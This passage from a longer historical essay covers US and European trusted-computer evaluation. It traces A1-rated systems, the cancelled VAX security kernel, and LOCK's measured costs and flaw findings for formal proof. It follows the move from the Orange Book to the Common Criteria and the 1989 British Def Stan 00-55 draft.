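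Computer security specialists wanted colleagues to review their specifications, while cryptographers were used to keeping designs secret. The Blacker team kept the formal specifications of the overall system unclassified, though for official use only, so that more people could check them. The specifications of the individual devices were Secret or higher, so outside reviewers could check the proofs only for the system as a whole.

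### Boeing, Gemini and the number of A1 ratings

Two other companies completed A1 evaluations: Boeing for its MLS LAN, a multilevel secure local area network, and Gemini for its GEMSOS operating system. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) groups them with SCOMP and Digital's VAX kernel as mostly expensive, special-purpose systems. They did not support the programming interfaces of more familiar operating systems, so customers could not count on running existing software. According to Smith, none of the four found a market outside a very narrow group of mainly defence customers.

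Smith also states that only SCOMP, GEMSOS and the MLS LAN completed A1 evaluations, which leaves out Blacker. Using the Center's historical list of evaluated products, Lipner counted four A1 evaluations among the 76 that the Center completed from 1984 to 1998. The fourth may be Blacker's, but it could also be a repeat evaluation of one of Smith's three, since some products were evaluated more than once.

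SCOMP accounts for only one of the four. It had the only A1 rating up to the end of 1990, and Honeywell aimed for B3 with the later version. The other three A1 evaluations ended between 1991 and 1995, two of them in the same year. There are two plausible ways to assign them:

- Blacker, the MLS LAN and GEMSOS had one each. In that case Smith simply missed Blacker.
- Blacker was not on the list, perhaps because the list was for vendors' products and Blacker was equipment for a government network. In that case the MLS LAN or GEMSOS went through an A1 evaluation twice, and Smith, who was writing about vendors, had a reason to leave Blacker out.

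Either way, four different systems earned the rating: SCOMP, Blacker, the MLS LAN and GEMSOS. The number of ratings is four if Blacker was on the list and five if it was not. Even five is very few for a programme that ran for about 15 years with the Defense Department's backing.

At least two of the four products depended on the government for more than a rating. ARPA helped fund SCOMP's development, and Blacker was built for a military network. The clearest test of whether seeking an A1 rating could work as an ordinary business decision came from a company that never finished its evaluation.

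### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation was a major computer manufacturer in the 1980s, and the VAX was its main line of machines. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes the VAX security kernel as a virtual machine monitor, which makes one computer behave like several, each able to run a complete operating system.

This design is attractive for a security kernel because a monitor can give each virtual machine a single security level and then mainly has to keep the machines apart. The operating systems running inside them don't have to be trusted, so most of the software stays out of the trusted computing base. In principle, customers can also keep using operating systems they already know, which was not possible with the special-purpose products that Smith describes. KVM had tried the same approach on IBM computers.

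Digital conceived the project in 1981, before the first draft of the Orange Book. A study in 1982 found it feasible, and a research prototype was running by 1984. Full testing by outside users did not begin until late 1989, and Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990.

The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 10,000 lines of Pascal in SCOMP's kernel, though the comparison is rough because statements and lines are different units. The formal top-level specification would have been more than 12,000 lines long, longer than SCOMP's entire kernel. MITRE's entire demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions, and by the late 1980s the description of a kernel's interface alone could be more than ten times that length.

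Digital never completed this specification. A project member told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the team "never really achieved" an ideal coupling between the formal work and the system's development. Digital therefore had at least a milder form of the problem that the System Development Corporation had worked to solve on Blacker.

The team was nonetheless confident that the kernel was "capable of receiving an A1 rating". This was a forecast, since the rating required a complete formal specification and the kernel did not have one in 1990. The team also reported that the field test was highly successful. That is good evidence that the system worked for the people who tried it, but not that the remaining proofs would have succeeded.

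Lipner, the manager responsible for the group, decided to cancel the kernel. He was not sceptical of security kernels, having worked on the Air Force's multilevel security problem at MITRE in the early 1970s, taken part in the Anderson panel, and reviewed the Orange Book before publication. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote his explanation that there was not a sufficient market. He judged cancelling the kernel a better business decision than shipping it and "living with an unprofitable offering".

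Several things had reduced the market. The VAX model Digital had intended the kernel for was near the end of its life, so it was slow and expensive compared with the company's newest machines. To save development time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in a local network, and potential users complained. The kernel was also a time-sharing system, and computing had largely moved to workstations. Digital had plans to deal with all of these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost.

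The State Department also restricted exports of operating systems rated B3 or A1, and Lipner expected the rules to interfere with many sales, even to close NATO allies. The US government was encouraging companies to build these systems while making them harder to sell abroad. Its reason was understandable, since an adversary's computer is harder to spy on if it is secure. Digital could not have avoided the restriction by dropping the formal proof and settling for B3.

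A1's share of the blame is less clear. The export problem followed directly from aiming for that class. The move to workstations would have hurt any new time-sharing product, verified or not, although one released soon after the 1984 prototype would have had more time to sell first. The formal specification can't have been holding up the product in 1989, because the field test went ahead without it. Building the kernel to A1 standards may have slowed the programming and testing, but how much is hard to say. Had Digital carried on, it would have had to finish the specification, complete the evaluation and update the hardware, and by then the newer hardware might have been out of date too.

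Smith writes that the kernel later "found its way into" at least one commercial product, the VAX 8800. But MacKenzie and Pottinger say that Digital never brought it to market, and Lipner's account of the cancellation agrees with theirs. Smith may have meant only that the kernel ran on that model. Lipner was in a much better position to know whether Digital had sold it.

Some of the people who worked on the kernel thought it had enough potential users to justify it, and they may have been right about how many people wanted such a system. Lipner had the harder task of judging whether those people would pay enough to cover Ethernet support, a move to newer machines and the rest of the formal work. SCOMP's record supports his view, because it sold fewer than 30 copies even with an A1 rating. But SCOMP was an unfamiliar system, whereas Digital could have offered its kernel to existing VAX customers,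 so SCOMP's sales probably understate how well the kernel could have sold. Both sides also had something to defend, since the team had spent years on the kernel and Lipner had cancelled it. On balance, Lipner's judgement seems safer, because he knew what the remaining work would cost and, after nearly two decades in the field, had good reason to want the project to succeed.

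## The LOCK project and the measured cost of A1 assurance

Honeywell and Digital gave up on A1 because of expected sales. The best evidence on what the formal work cost, and on which mistakes it caught, comes from LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel. The Center started it to meet or exceed the A1 requirements, and Honeywell won the contract in 1987. Honeywell left the computer business two years later. According to Cryptosmith's *A Memoir of Secure Computing Corporation*, on Richard Smith's website, the Defense Department was keen to keep the team out of foreign hands, and the team became a separate company, Secure Computing. Development ended in 1992 and cost about $23 million.

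Government contractors had to record their employees' hours by task, and LOCK had more than 318 tasks. The Defense Contract Audit Agency audited the records. For the cost study published in 2001, Smith sorted the hours into categories, asked senior members of the project to check them, and went back over the data three times. The results are much more reliable than the recollections that make up a lot of the evidence on A1. The closest British equivalent is the data from SHOLIS, a naval system proved under the 1991 standard. Smith was an insider, however, and recalls in *Multilevel Security and Internet Servers* that he was the lead systems engineer on the mail guard that grew out of LOCK. He had a reason to present the work favourably, but he is frank in the cost study about where it failed.

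### From policy to proof

LOCK looked like Unix to its users. The Unix part ran outside the trusted computing base and could not override it, so nobody had to prove anything about it. The trusted computing base still had 115,887 lines of code, more than twice the size of Digital's kernel. A separate processor made the access decisions, so a hostile program on the main machine could not easily reach them. With that extra processor, LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the manufacturer's ordinary Unix machine.

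The team began by annotating the Orange Book to define its terms precisely enough to build from, and found ambiguities that could have led to security flaws. It then wrote a security policy and a formal top-level specification in the language of the Gypsy verification tool. The policy used noninterference, rather than the Bell–LaPadula rules, as the property to prove. The mathematicians had to prove the two documents consistent, and people then compared the specification with the source code.

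At first the programmers and mathematicians worked from different descriptions of the design and found it hard to work together. The LOCK team created a shared format that programmers could read and mathematicians could easily translate into Gypsy. The Blacker project had instead trained each group in the other's methods.

The policy and specification took 13,219 lines of Gypsy. The mathematicians had to add another 20,676 lines of lemmas, intermediate results that guide the prover, to get the tool to complete its proofs. The proofs ran so slowly that one mathematician checked three at once on separate computers. Some people doubted whether Gypsy's reasoning was sound, but the proofs were too long to check by hand.

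The team had more success with proofs written for other mathematicians, which left out the obvious steps. These made it clearer why the system was secure, but a reader could miss an error that a machine would catch. Published theory could be wrong too. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) argued that a theorem by Haigh and Young, who had extended noninterference for LOCK's predecessor, was incorrect.

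All these proofs were about the design. The team tried to specify the code in Gypsy, but the specifications became too complex for the tool. Saydjari's *LOCK* (2002) likewise reports that the tools seemed able to verify only the design. At the rate of 2 to 6 lines a day quoted earlier, proving the code would have taken 80 to 240 person-years, compared with about 20 for the formal work the team did.

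### What the formal work cost

These are the hours that Smith counted for the software, leaving out programme management and hardware:

| Work | Labour hours |
|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 |
| Trusted computing base: software | 64,448 |
| Trusted computing base: formal assurance | 37,581 |
| Unix environment | 18,250 |
| Encryption software | 19,490 |
| Encryption software: assurance | 6,582 |
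| Integration and testing | 36,192 |
| Total | 211,391 |

The formal assurance took 37,581 hours, which added 58 percent to the 64,448 hours of designing, writing and unit-testing the trusted software. Including assurance work on the encryption software, the total was 44,163 hours, or 26 percent on top of the other 167,228 hours in the table. But the encryption work followed the government's rules for cryptographic equipment, which didn't involve formal methods. Without it, the A1 formal work added about 22 percent to the rest of the software labour.

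Most of this time went into stating what to prove in a form the tool could use, and a fairly small part went into the proofs themselves. The specifications and lemmas took 21,635 hours, matching the specification to the code took 9,217, and running the proofs, supporting the tools and analysing covert channels took the remaining 6,729.

The 58 percent is probably too high as a measure of the work proof adds to a trusted system, because the 64,448 hours leave out the system engineering, integration and testing that such software also needs. If all of that work in the table had been for the trusted computing base, proof would have added 29 percent. The true figure should be between the two. Some of the formal work would also have been necessary for class B3, which already required a formal policy model.

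However, the figure underestimates the full effort A1 required. LOCK never went through a complete evaluation, and the team matched the specification to the code only for the data structures and two of the services in the trusted computing base. The hours also don't reflect how hard it was to find qualified people. Productive members of the formal team generally had graduate degrees, and leaders with experience of such projects were very rare.

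It is also unclear how the formal work affected the programmers' productivity. They may have worked more slowly because their code had to match a rigorous specification, or they may have saved time because the formal work had already exposed mistakes in the design. They produced 1.8 lines an hour on the trusted software, compared with about 4 on the core of the Unix environment, but that core started from existing Unix code, so the difference can't be attributed to assurance.

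Honeywell hoped for at best 5 percent more sales from choosing A1 over B3. If a vendor's software labour rose by 22 percent, as on LOCK, those extra sales would cover the increase only if total sales were already more than four times the original labour cost, even ignoring the cost of making the extra machines. If B3 had required half of the formal work anyway, sales would still have to be more than twice the original labour cost.

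### What the formal work found

Smith also recorded which activity had uncovered each known flaw in LOCK's multilevel security:

| Activity | Share of these flaws | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities found 68 percent of the flaws in 47 percent of the hours. Per hour, they found more than four times as many flaws as integration and testing did. The proofs look especially efficient, but no one could have done them without the specifications.

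The comparison is unfair to testing for several reasons. Integration and testing had to get the whole system working, but the table omits the other kinds of bugs this work found. The formal work also began earlier, so it could find many of the flaws first, and nobody knows how many the testers would have caught later. LOCK's testing was also limited, because the project began as research and put formal assurance first. The team never systematically tried every kind of access at a set of security levels. When engineers ran such tests on the later mail guard, they found numerous flaws in its multilevel security. Some were probably mistakes in the code that implemented a verified design, a problem Boyer and Moore had warned about.

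The sample may also have been small. Smith gives only percentages for LOCK, not counts. The smallest total that fits all five percentages is 28 flaws, of which the formal work would have found 19. If that was the total, a few flaws more or less would change the percentages noticeably.

The company could not hire enough mathematicians to finish the formal work before programming started, and it feared that a long delay would get the project cancelled. So while the programmers wrote the code, the mathematicians wrote the formal specification, then completed the proofs during system testing. Flaws uncovered by the proofs at that stage tended to be more troublesome than those found by testing, because they were in the requirements or the design and needed larger changes to correct. LOCK therefore got only part of the benefit that Neumann had expected from design proof.

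Roger Schell disputed the figures. According to Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, Schell had seen completely different numbers on other A1 projects, notably Blacker, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith rejected this and pointed out that Schell had no documentation. LOCK did fall short of A1 in matching the specification to the code, so it isn't a perfect example of the process. But without Blacker's numbers, we can't tell whether a more complete effort would have cost less or found more.

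### The Standard Mail Guard

By the time LOCK was working, its intended users had moved from time-sharing to networked personal computers. The armed services usually gave each security level its own network, and people carried disks from one to another. The company therefore turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which let people on a Secret network exchange unclassified email with people outside it. The work cost roughly $9 million and took about 18 months to reach its first installation, in 1994. About half of the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable.

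The guard relied on type enforcement, a mechanism that LOCK had introduced alongside the usual security labels. Type enforcement gives each program a domain and each piece of data a type, and a table states what each domain may do with each type. Smith (1994), in *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard*, describes how the guard used this to force every message through a filter. In simplified form, for mail leaving the Secret network:

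| Program | Messages awaiting review | Approved messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mail program on the Secret side | Write | No access |
| Filter | Read | Write |
| Mail program on the unclassified side | No access | Read |

The mail programs were ordinary commercial software and might contain many bugs. But the only path from one side to the other went through the filter, and neither mail program could change the table.

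The guard existed to move messages from a Secret network to an unclassified one, which multilevel security forbids, so its software, like the print spooler, needed an exemption. For the first version, the formal analysis showed that the system enforced multilevel security except where privileged software bypassed it. Smith concedes in the cost study that this made the analysis "irrelevant", since the product's whole purpose was to bypass multilevel security. In later releases the team extended the formal policy to cover how the guard was supposed to work.

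In the 1994 paper, Smith had made the stronger claim that the assurance showed a message would cross if and only if the filters accepted it. The later account is easier to believe because in it Smith admits a weakness in his own product. Even the stronger claim did not establish that the filters were any good. One of them looked for a line of text in which the message's author had to type its classification. Even if this filter was proved always to run, a Secret message that somebody had marked as unclassified could still have passed it.

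### Why the guard's figures look so different

According to the cost study's abstract, only 14 percent of the flaws detected in the guard were of a type that formal assurance could find. By the study's own counts, the share was 12 percent. In one 90-day period, the developers, testers and formal team found about 205 flaws, 24 of which concerned multilevel security. The formal team found 39 flaws of all kinds, or 19 percent of the total.

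These figures are consistent with the 68 percent for LOCK, which was a share of the multilevel-security flaws alone. If formal methods had also caught 68 percent of such flaws in the guard, that would be about 16 of the 24, or 8 percent of the 205. The formal team's total was higher because its members also noticed flaws outside multilevel security. These must have made up at least 15 of the team's 39, although finding them wasn't its job.

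Smith attributes the discovery of 28 percent of the guard's multilevel-security flaws to its formal specifications and 23 percent to the proofs, similar to the results for LOCK. But no whole number of flaws out of 24 gives either percentage. Both fit a total of 39, so they may be shares of everything the formal team found.

The count covers reported problems, and a leak of secrets counts the same as a minor fault. By this count, Smith judged the formal team much less productive than the testers, because it took a third to a half as much effort as testing but found only a fifth of the flaws. That judgment is probably right, but not certainly, because the other 166 or so flaws include those found by developers as well as testers. To match the formal team's rate, the testers would have needed to find between 78 and 117 of those flaws.

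The formally assured LOCK was too unreliable for serious use. One leak may matter more than a hundred crashes to someone who has to protect secrets, but a guard that keeps crashing is no use to them either. The guard's engineers inherited about 300 known flaws from LOCK, none of them in multilevel security. They ran hundreds of tests, including an acceptance test of more than 500 hours, before they had a machine that could run for weeks under load. Neither the policy nor the specification required the system to stay up, so no proof about them could have shown that it would.

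### Selling the evidence without the rating

Neither LOCK nor the guard ever completed an A1 evaluation. The team had written all the documents A1 required, and government representatives had reviewed them along the way, but the Center's evaluators might still have demanded expensive revisions or objected to design decisions made years before. Smith explains that a new and struggling company could not afford that risk. The company had expected the National Security Agency to pay, since the guard was the agency's own project, but Smith recalls that the agency wasn't institutionally prepared to pay when the time came. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

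Instead, the company gave its assurance documents directly to customers. Individual sites and the Defense Information Systems Agency used them and extensive third-party testing to decide whether to approve the guard for classified data. The National Security Agency adopted the guard based on the same assurance argument. According to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, a couple of dozen systems went into military command centres.

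So the formal evidence was useful to these customers even without a certificate. They could manage without a grade because they were government bodies that already had procedures for approving systems and access to experts. An ordinary company choosing a computer would have found Gypsy specifications much less useful.

Secure Computing depended mainly on defence contracts until 1994, when it announced Sidewinder, a commercial firewall. Earl Boebert, the company's leading technical thinker, had worked out how to build a firewall around type enforcement. If an attacker took over the firewall's mail program, for example, the table of permissions would still stop that program from reaching the internal network.

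To reduce cost and complexity, the company put Sidewinder on an ordinary Pentium machine with a commercial version of Unix and left out the military security labels (Smith, 1995, *Sidewinder*). The firewall kept type enforcement and essentially the same architecture as the mail guard. LOCK's proofs did not apply to it, because they were about security labels in a trusted computing base that Sidewinder did not use.

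## How the United States lowered its demand, from A1 to the Common Criteria

Secure Computing avoided an A1 evaluation partly because it feared the Center would demand expensive changes to a finished design. Other vendors' experience suggests the fear was reasonable.

### How an evaluation worked

An evaluation began with a visit from two or three evaluators, who judged whether the planned design could reach the class the vendor wanted. If the Center accepted the product, a team of three to five advised the vendor during development. Once the design was settled, a larger team studied the documents and wrote a report of 100 to 200 pages on how the product met each requirement. A board of senior specialists questioned the team about the report. In the final phase the team ran the vendor's tests and its own, and for an A1 product it also reviewed the proofs.

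All of this depended on what the Orange Book's words meant, and the drafters found that they often disagreed about that. At class B3, for example, users had to be able to list the people and groups who could not open a file, as well as those who could. If Alice was on the permitted list but belonged to a group on the forbidden list, the text did not specify whether she could open the file. The drafters had not noticed the problem, and Schaefer knows of no satisfactory answer to it.

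The Center treated its answers to such questions as case law, so that every vendor would face the same rules. Each ruling went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision, which took from weeks to years. In the meantime, evaluators could not safely advise a vendor who had to choose between two architectures, because the ruling might later contradict them. The rulings seemed always to add requirements, which products already under evaluation had to meet. People at the Center called this "criteria creep". Some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. In at least two cases, one at A1 and one at B2, Schaefer pushed the Center's senior management to end a stalemate.

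The arguments survive in an online forum that the Center opened to evaluators and vendors in 1985. One entry from 1988 defines "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner quotes it to illustrate the evaluators' outlook. He also describes a vendor whose system included a computer used only for administration. The evaluators required the vendor to isolate the security software on that computer, even though the machine had no untrusted users or programs.

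The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more because they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were not used by the vendors' own developers.

Few people had years of experience in computer security, and many of those preferred building systems to checking other people's. So the Center hired young computer science graduates, and vendors complained that the evaluators knew less than the developers they were judging. Schaefer concludes that the slow, overcautious process drove vendors away. Schaefer was the Center's chief scientist and Lipner worked for a vendor, so their agreement about the delays and shifting requirements is fairly strong evidence of both.

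### Two products that missed their classes

The first draft of the Orange Book gave RACF, IBM's add-on for controlling access to files on its mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. In 1984 the Center rated RACF C1, one class lower, and no other product ever received that rating.

Lipner and Schaefer give different reasons. Lipner recalls that discussion centred on object reuse, the requirement that a new file must not contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much. According to Schaefer, the problem was that customers could switch off the audit log, which they sometimes wanted to do for better performance. Both accounts may be right, since C2 required object reuse controls and auditing, and failing either requirement would have been enough to miss C2. A competing product, ACF2, met the C2 requirements at about the same time.

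Schaefer writes that KVM, one of the draft's examples for A1, met all the A1 requirements for architecture and formal verification but would have received a D. Its kernel kept virtual machines apart, but it could not identify which of several people using the same virtual machine had opened a file. C2 and every class above it required a record of what each individual did. Because each grade combined function and assurance, formal verification could not make up for the missing record.

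### Ratings for old releases

A rating applied to one release of a product. By the end of a long evaluation, the vendor was usually selling a version several maintenance releases newer, so a customer had to choose between the rated version and the current one.

The Center's remedy was a Ratings Maintenance Program, in which a vendor's own trained staff analysed the changes in each release and defended their analysis before the board. The program covered only classes up to B1, and while Schaefer was at the Center, its staff could not agree on how to apply it at B2 or above. The vendors who had invested most in assurance therefore had no cheap way to keep their ratings current.

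Networks made the problem worse. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that none of the computers the Center had rated had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. For some, adding that software would void the rating and introduce unevaluated code on which security depended.

### What buyers did with the ratings

The short list of classes was supposed to suit procurement officers, but one of them refused to let the Air Force specify a B2 or equivalent operating system. Honeywell's Multics had been the first product to earn a B2 rating, and only Multics could have met the requirement in time, so the officer considered the requirement anticompetitive.

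That was a reasonable way to apply the principle of competition, but it meant that customers could not ask for a B2 system until a second vendor had built one, and a second vendor had little reason to build one until customers asked. Other buyers asked for too much, specifying A1 where B1 would have been enough, or set strict requirements and then waived them.

The Center's own managers also disliked the products on its list. Schaefer could not persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use any of them. They would not use Dockmaster, the Center's own Multics system, or even Windows NT, which had only a C2 rating. Trusted systems were awkward to use, and the rules against reading up and writing down confused new users.

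Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment on military email, in which a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable when messages had different classifications. By 1990 it was also clear that commercial customers did not want classification labels. The drafters had expected vendors to start with C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move to higher classes as the market grew. But if customers didn't want labels, vendors had little reason to go past C2.

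### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee on information security required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The Center promoted this policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 did not require a formal model, a formal specification or a proof.

These are the evaluations the Center completed, from the figures Lipner gives. They include repeat evaluations of some products:

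| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20** | **56** | **76** |

Lipner thinks the policy worked, in the sense that a government customer could hardly buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. But it took effect late. The Center had completed at most 15 of the 32 C2 evaluations by the end of 1992, and its busiest years were 1994 and 1995, with a combined 28 evaluations across all classes.

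It is also unclear how much the policy changed the products. Vendors might well have added passwords, file permissions and logs anyway, and Lipner leaves that question open.

Lipner reports that vendors started no new systems aimed at class B2 or above after the Center turned its attention to C2. Of the 15 evaluations at those classes, 12 ended after 1990, but these 12 were either of projects already under way, such as Blacker, or repeat evaluations.

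### Europe separates function from assurance

The Center evaluated only American vendors' products, which encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint draft, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC).

ITSEC graded a product's functions and assurance separately. The function classes F1 to F5 roughly matched the features of C1 to B3, and F6 to F10 covered needs that the Orange Book mostly left out, such as keeping a system available and protecting data on a network. The assurance levels ran from E1, which required testing, to E6, which required formal models, formal descriptions and formal proof that they agreed. E6 was roughly equivalent to the assurance part of A1, but a vendor could now combine it with very simple functions.

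The National Research Council saw advantages in the American approach of using only a few grades. Demand concentrates on a few kinds of product, so vendors can spread their costs over more customers. Evaluators get faster because they see many similar products, and inexperienced buyers are less likely to choose a useless combination of features.

But the council also saw that vendors got no credit for anything outside the grades. LOCK went beyond A1 in some respects, but no rating could show this. A system designed to prevent unauthorised changes to business records might not qualify for a rating at all, even if it suited companies better than one built to keep secrets. The council concluded that the United States should somewhat loosen the tie between function and assurance, and that guidelines would help inexperienced buyers more than a grade that made their problem look simple.

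Schaefer still thinks the fixed classes were right. He argues that if everyone can write slightly different requirements, even sophisticated customers will struggle to compare products. He has a point, because an assurance level alone shows how thoroughly someone checked a vendor's claims, not whether the claims are useful. But the European approach had a clear advantage for proof, since proofs are easiest for small devices that do one thing. Such devices could not get the Orange Book's top grade unless they also had all the functions of B3.

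### The Common Criteria and the retreat from evaluation

At the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC and kept the separation of function from assurance. iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) describes the current European edition, whose assurance levels run from EAL1, for functionally tested products, to EAL7, for products with a formally verified design.

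In the United States, commercial laboratories took over most of the Center's evaluation work. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a government body, approves the laboratories and validates their results. NIAP approved its first laboratories in 2000, and Hardy wrote in 2004 that it had approved eight and validated about 50 products. That is a faster pace than the Center's 76 evaluations in 15 years.

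The early Common Criteria evaluations still involved much design documentation and frequent rulings on wording. In the late 1990s, security researchers began publicising flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. By 2005, some of the national bodies running the scheme were questioning its value. They eventually decided that examining products in detail brought no benefit, and moved to narrow lists of security features with set tests for each.

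The main purpose of the Orange Book had been to evaluate whole operating systems. Lipner reports that the American scheme announced in March 2014 that such broad evaluation did not improve security enough to justify its cost. The scheme would now test only specific features.

Most evaluated products were evaluated largely by reading documents, and their poor record is good evidence against that method. It is much weaker evidence against proof, because very few of the products had a formally verified design. Customers had bought too few verified operating systems for anyone to compare them with unverified ones under attack on a useful scale.

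### What the United States accepts now

A vendor seeking an American certificate for an operating system now works to a protection profile, a document that specifies the security features a type of product needs and how a laboratory should check them. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is version 4.3 of a text that NIAP revised heavily in 2015, the year after its announcement.

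Products evaluated by this route are certified at EAL1, the lowest level on the assurance scale. Oracle announced that Oracle Linux 7 had passed an evaluation against version 4.1 of this profile and also at EAL1. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a list in a public database of certificates, includes a two-year American certificate, issued in June 2026 at EAL1, for the operating system in a line of Juniper network switches.

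In 1985 the Department of Defense wanted a formally verified design for its riskiest installations. The US government now asks vendors of general-purpose operating systems for a checklist of features and a set of tests. This demand is much smaller, but vendors can meet it for products that people buy.

### Where formal proof survives

The top two levels of the Common Criteria, EAL6 and EAL7, still require formal methods. EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy. EAL7 also requires a formal specification of the product's interface and high-level design, with proofs that the two correspond. Like A1, EAL7 does not require proof of the source code.

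At least three products hold EAL7 certificates. (A plus sign after a level means that the vendor also met some requirements beyond it.)

| Product | Level | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Thales MultiApp V5.1 Java Card virtual machine | EAL7 | France, valid to February 2031 |
| Fox-IT Fort Fox data diode | EAL7+ | Netherlands, valid to September 2028 |
| Arbit data diode | EAL7+ | Germany, recently renewed |

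A data diode lets data travel between two networks in only one direction, for example into a secret network but never out of it. It does the same basic job as the Standard Mail Guard's table of permissions, but it uses hardware and doesn't need to read the messages. Arbit states that its certificate applies to the hardware platform, so it does not guarantee the software that customers run on either side. A data diode is about as simple as a security device can be, and products of that kind did not fit well into the Orange Book's scheme.

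The Thales product is a Java Card virtual machine, software that runs small applications, called applets, on a smart card and keeps them from interfering with one another, so that a payment applet and an identity applet can share a chip. According to the record of its certificate in sec-certs, the formal model covers only the instructions that applets use while they are running. Thales proved, for instance, that running an applet cannot change the list of applets registered on the card. The model does not cover installing and deleting applets, which do change that list.

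Even this took a lot of formal work. *Towards the formal certification of security products*, from the French research institute CEA-List, explains that the models and proofs for such a certificate can run to tens of thousands of lines, as LOCK's did. CEA-List developed tools that automatically apply a general security property to each line of code and generate tens of thousands of small proofs. Thales used these tools to move from EAL6, which it reached in 2022, to EAL7.

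An entire operating system has also reached EAL7. *Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base* (Bolignano, 2019) describes ProvenCore, a small secure operating system that the French company Prove & Run began in 2009 and aimed to prove down to the code. Proof at that level is close to what the Orange Book's drafters had in mind for class A2. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2019), certified version 1.0 ten years after the project began. That certificate is now more than seven years old, and certificates normally move to an archive after five years.

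EAL6 is more common, especially for smart-card chips. Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the official international list, included chips and card software from Samsung, STMicroelectronics and NXP at EAL6+ in June 2024, with certificates valid until 2029. Demand is steady enough for specialist firms to serve it. CLEARSY's *Common Criteria standard* (2026) advertises formal models for microelectronics companies that want EAL6 or EAL6+.

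These certificates come mostly from Europe, where governments have their own arrangements for recognising them. ANSSI, for example, certifies products under a European Union scheme or an older agreement among European agencies. The worldwide arrangement, to which the United States belongs, recognises a certificate at EAL3 or above only as EAL2 unless the product also meets a protection profile that the member countries developed together. Under that arrangement, a product with a formally verified design but no such profile is therefore recognised only at EAL2, which requires no formal methods.

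## The 1991 British standard and the dispute over it

The Ministry of Defence circulated a draft of Def Stan 00-55 in May 1989, two years after American policy had turned towards class C2. The British standard was more ambitious than class A1, which required proof only of the design, because it required suppliers to link the specification to the code by mathematical argument.

### Why the ministry wanted a standard

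Work on the standard began inside the ministry in the early 1980s, but public pressure for it came in 1986, when the government's Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development expressed concern about software in safety-critical applications. Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, describes how the ministry then set out to reduce the risk from software flaws in defence equipment. Geary worked for the ministry on naval systems, so the article is an insider's defence of the new standards.

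Engineers had traditionally inspected simple mechanical systems to see how they might fail, and added safety rules when something unexpected went wrong. Geary argues that this no longer worked for systems controlled by software, because the technology changed too fast for experience to accumulate and a tiny mistake in a program could have a large effect. People could not always take over when the computer failed, because many modern weapons needed faster and more accurate reactions than people have. The ministry therefore wanted to find flaws in specifications and designs before equipment entered service. Geary adds that a design change typically costs 100 times as much after production as during specification and design.

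The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets international standards for electrical equipment, was also preparing a standard for safety-related software, for use in civilian industry. On 28 April 1989 an MP asked why the ministry needed its own. According to Hansard (1989), the minister, Tim Sainsbury, replied that the ministry normally preferred international standards, but no adequate one existed and the IEC had started later. Officials were consulting the British members of the IEC's working group to make the two texts as similar as possible.

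According to Hansard, an MP asked in June 1989 whether the government would extend the standard beyond defence to the planned nuclear reactors at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, which would depend on computers for their primary protection.

### The rules in the 1989 draft

Sean Matthews, of the University of Edinburgh's artificial intelligence department, saw a copy of the draft at the end of June 1989. The next day he typed out its main rules from memory for an online forum on computer risks, which published them in *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (6 July 1989). The forum's moderator was Peter Neumann of SRI, who had defended design proof against Boyer and Moore.

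Many of the rules restricted how programmers could write the software. The right-hand column gives the likely reason for each:

| Rule, as Matthews recalled it | How it makes a program easier to analyse |
|---|---|
| No dynamic memory allocation, and so no explicit recursion | Designers can work out in advance how much memory the program needs |
| No interrupts except a regular clock | Other events cannot break into a calculation and change its data |
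| One processor, and no multiprocessing | The steps happen in a single order |
| No assembler; a language with formally defined syntax and well-defined semantics | Every statement has one definite meaning |
| No optimising compilers | The machine code stays closer to the source code |
| No unreachable code, unused variables or uninitialised variables | Tools can detect these likely mistakes without running the program |

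The ban on multiprocessing shows how much such rules can simplify a proof. If two processors each carry out 10 steps on shared data, the steps can happen in 184,756 orders and a proof has to cover all of them, whereas with one processor and no interruptions there is only one order.

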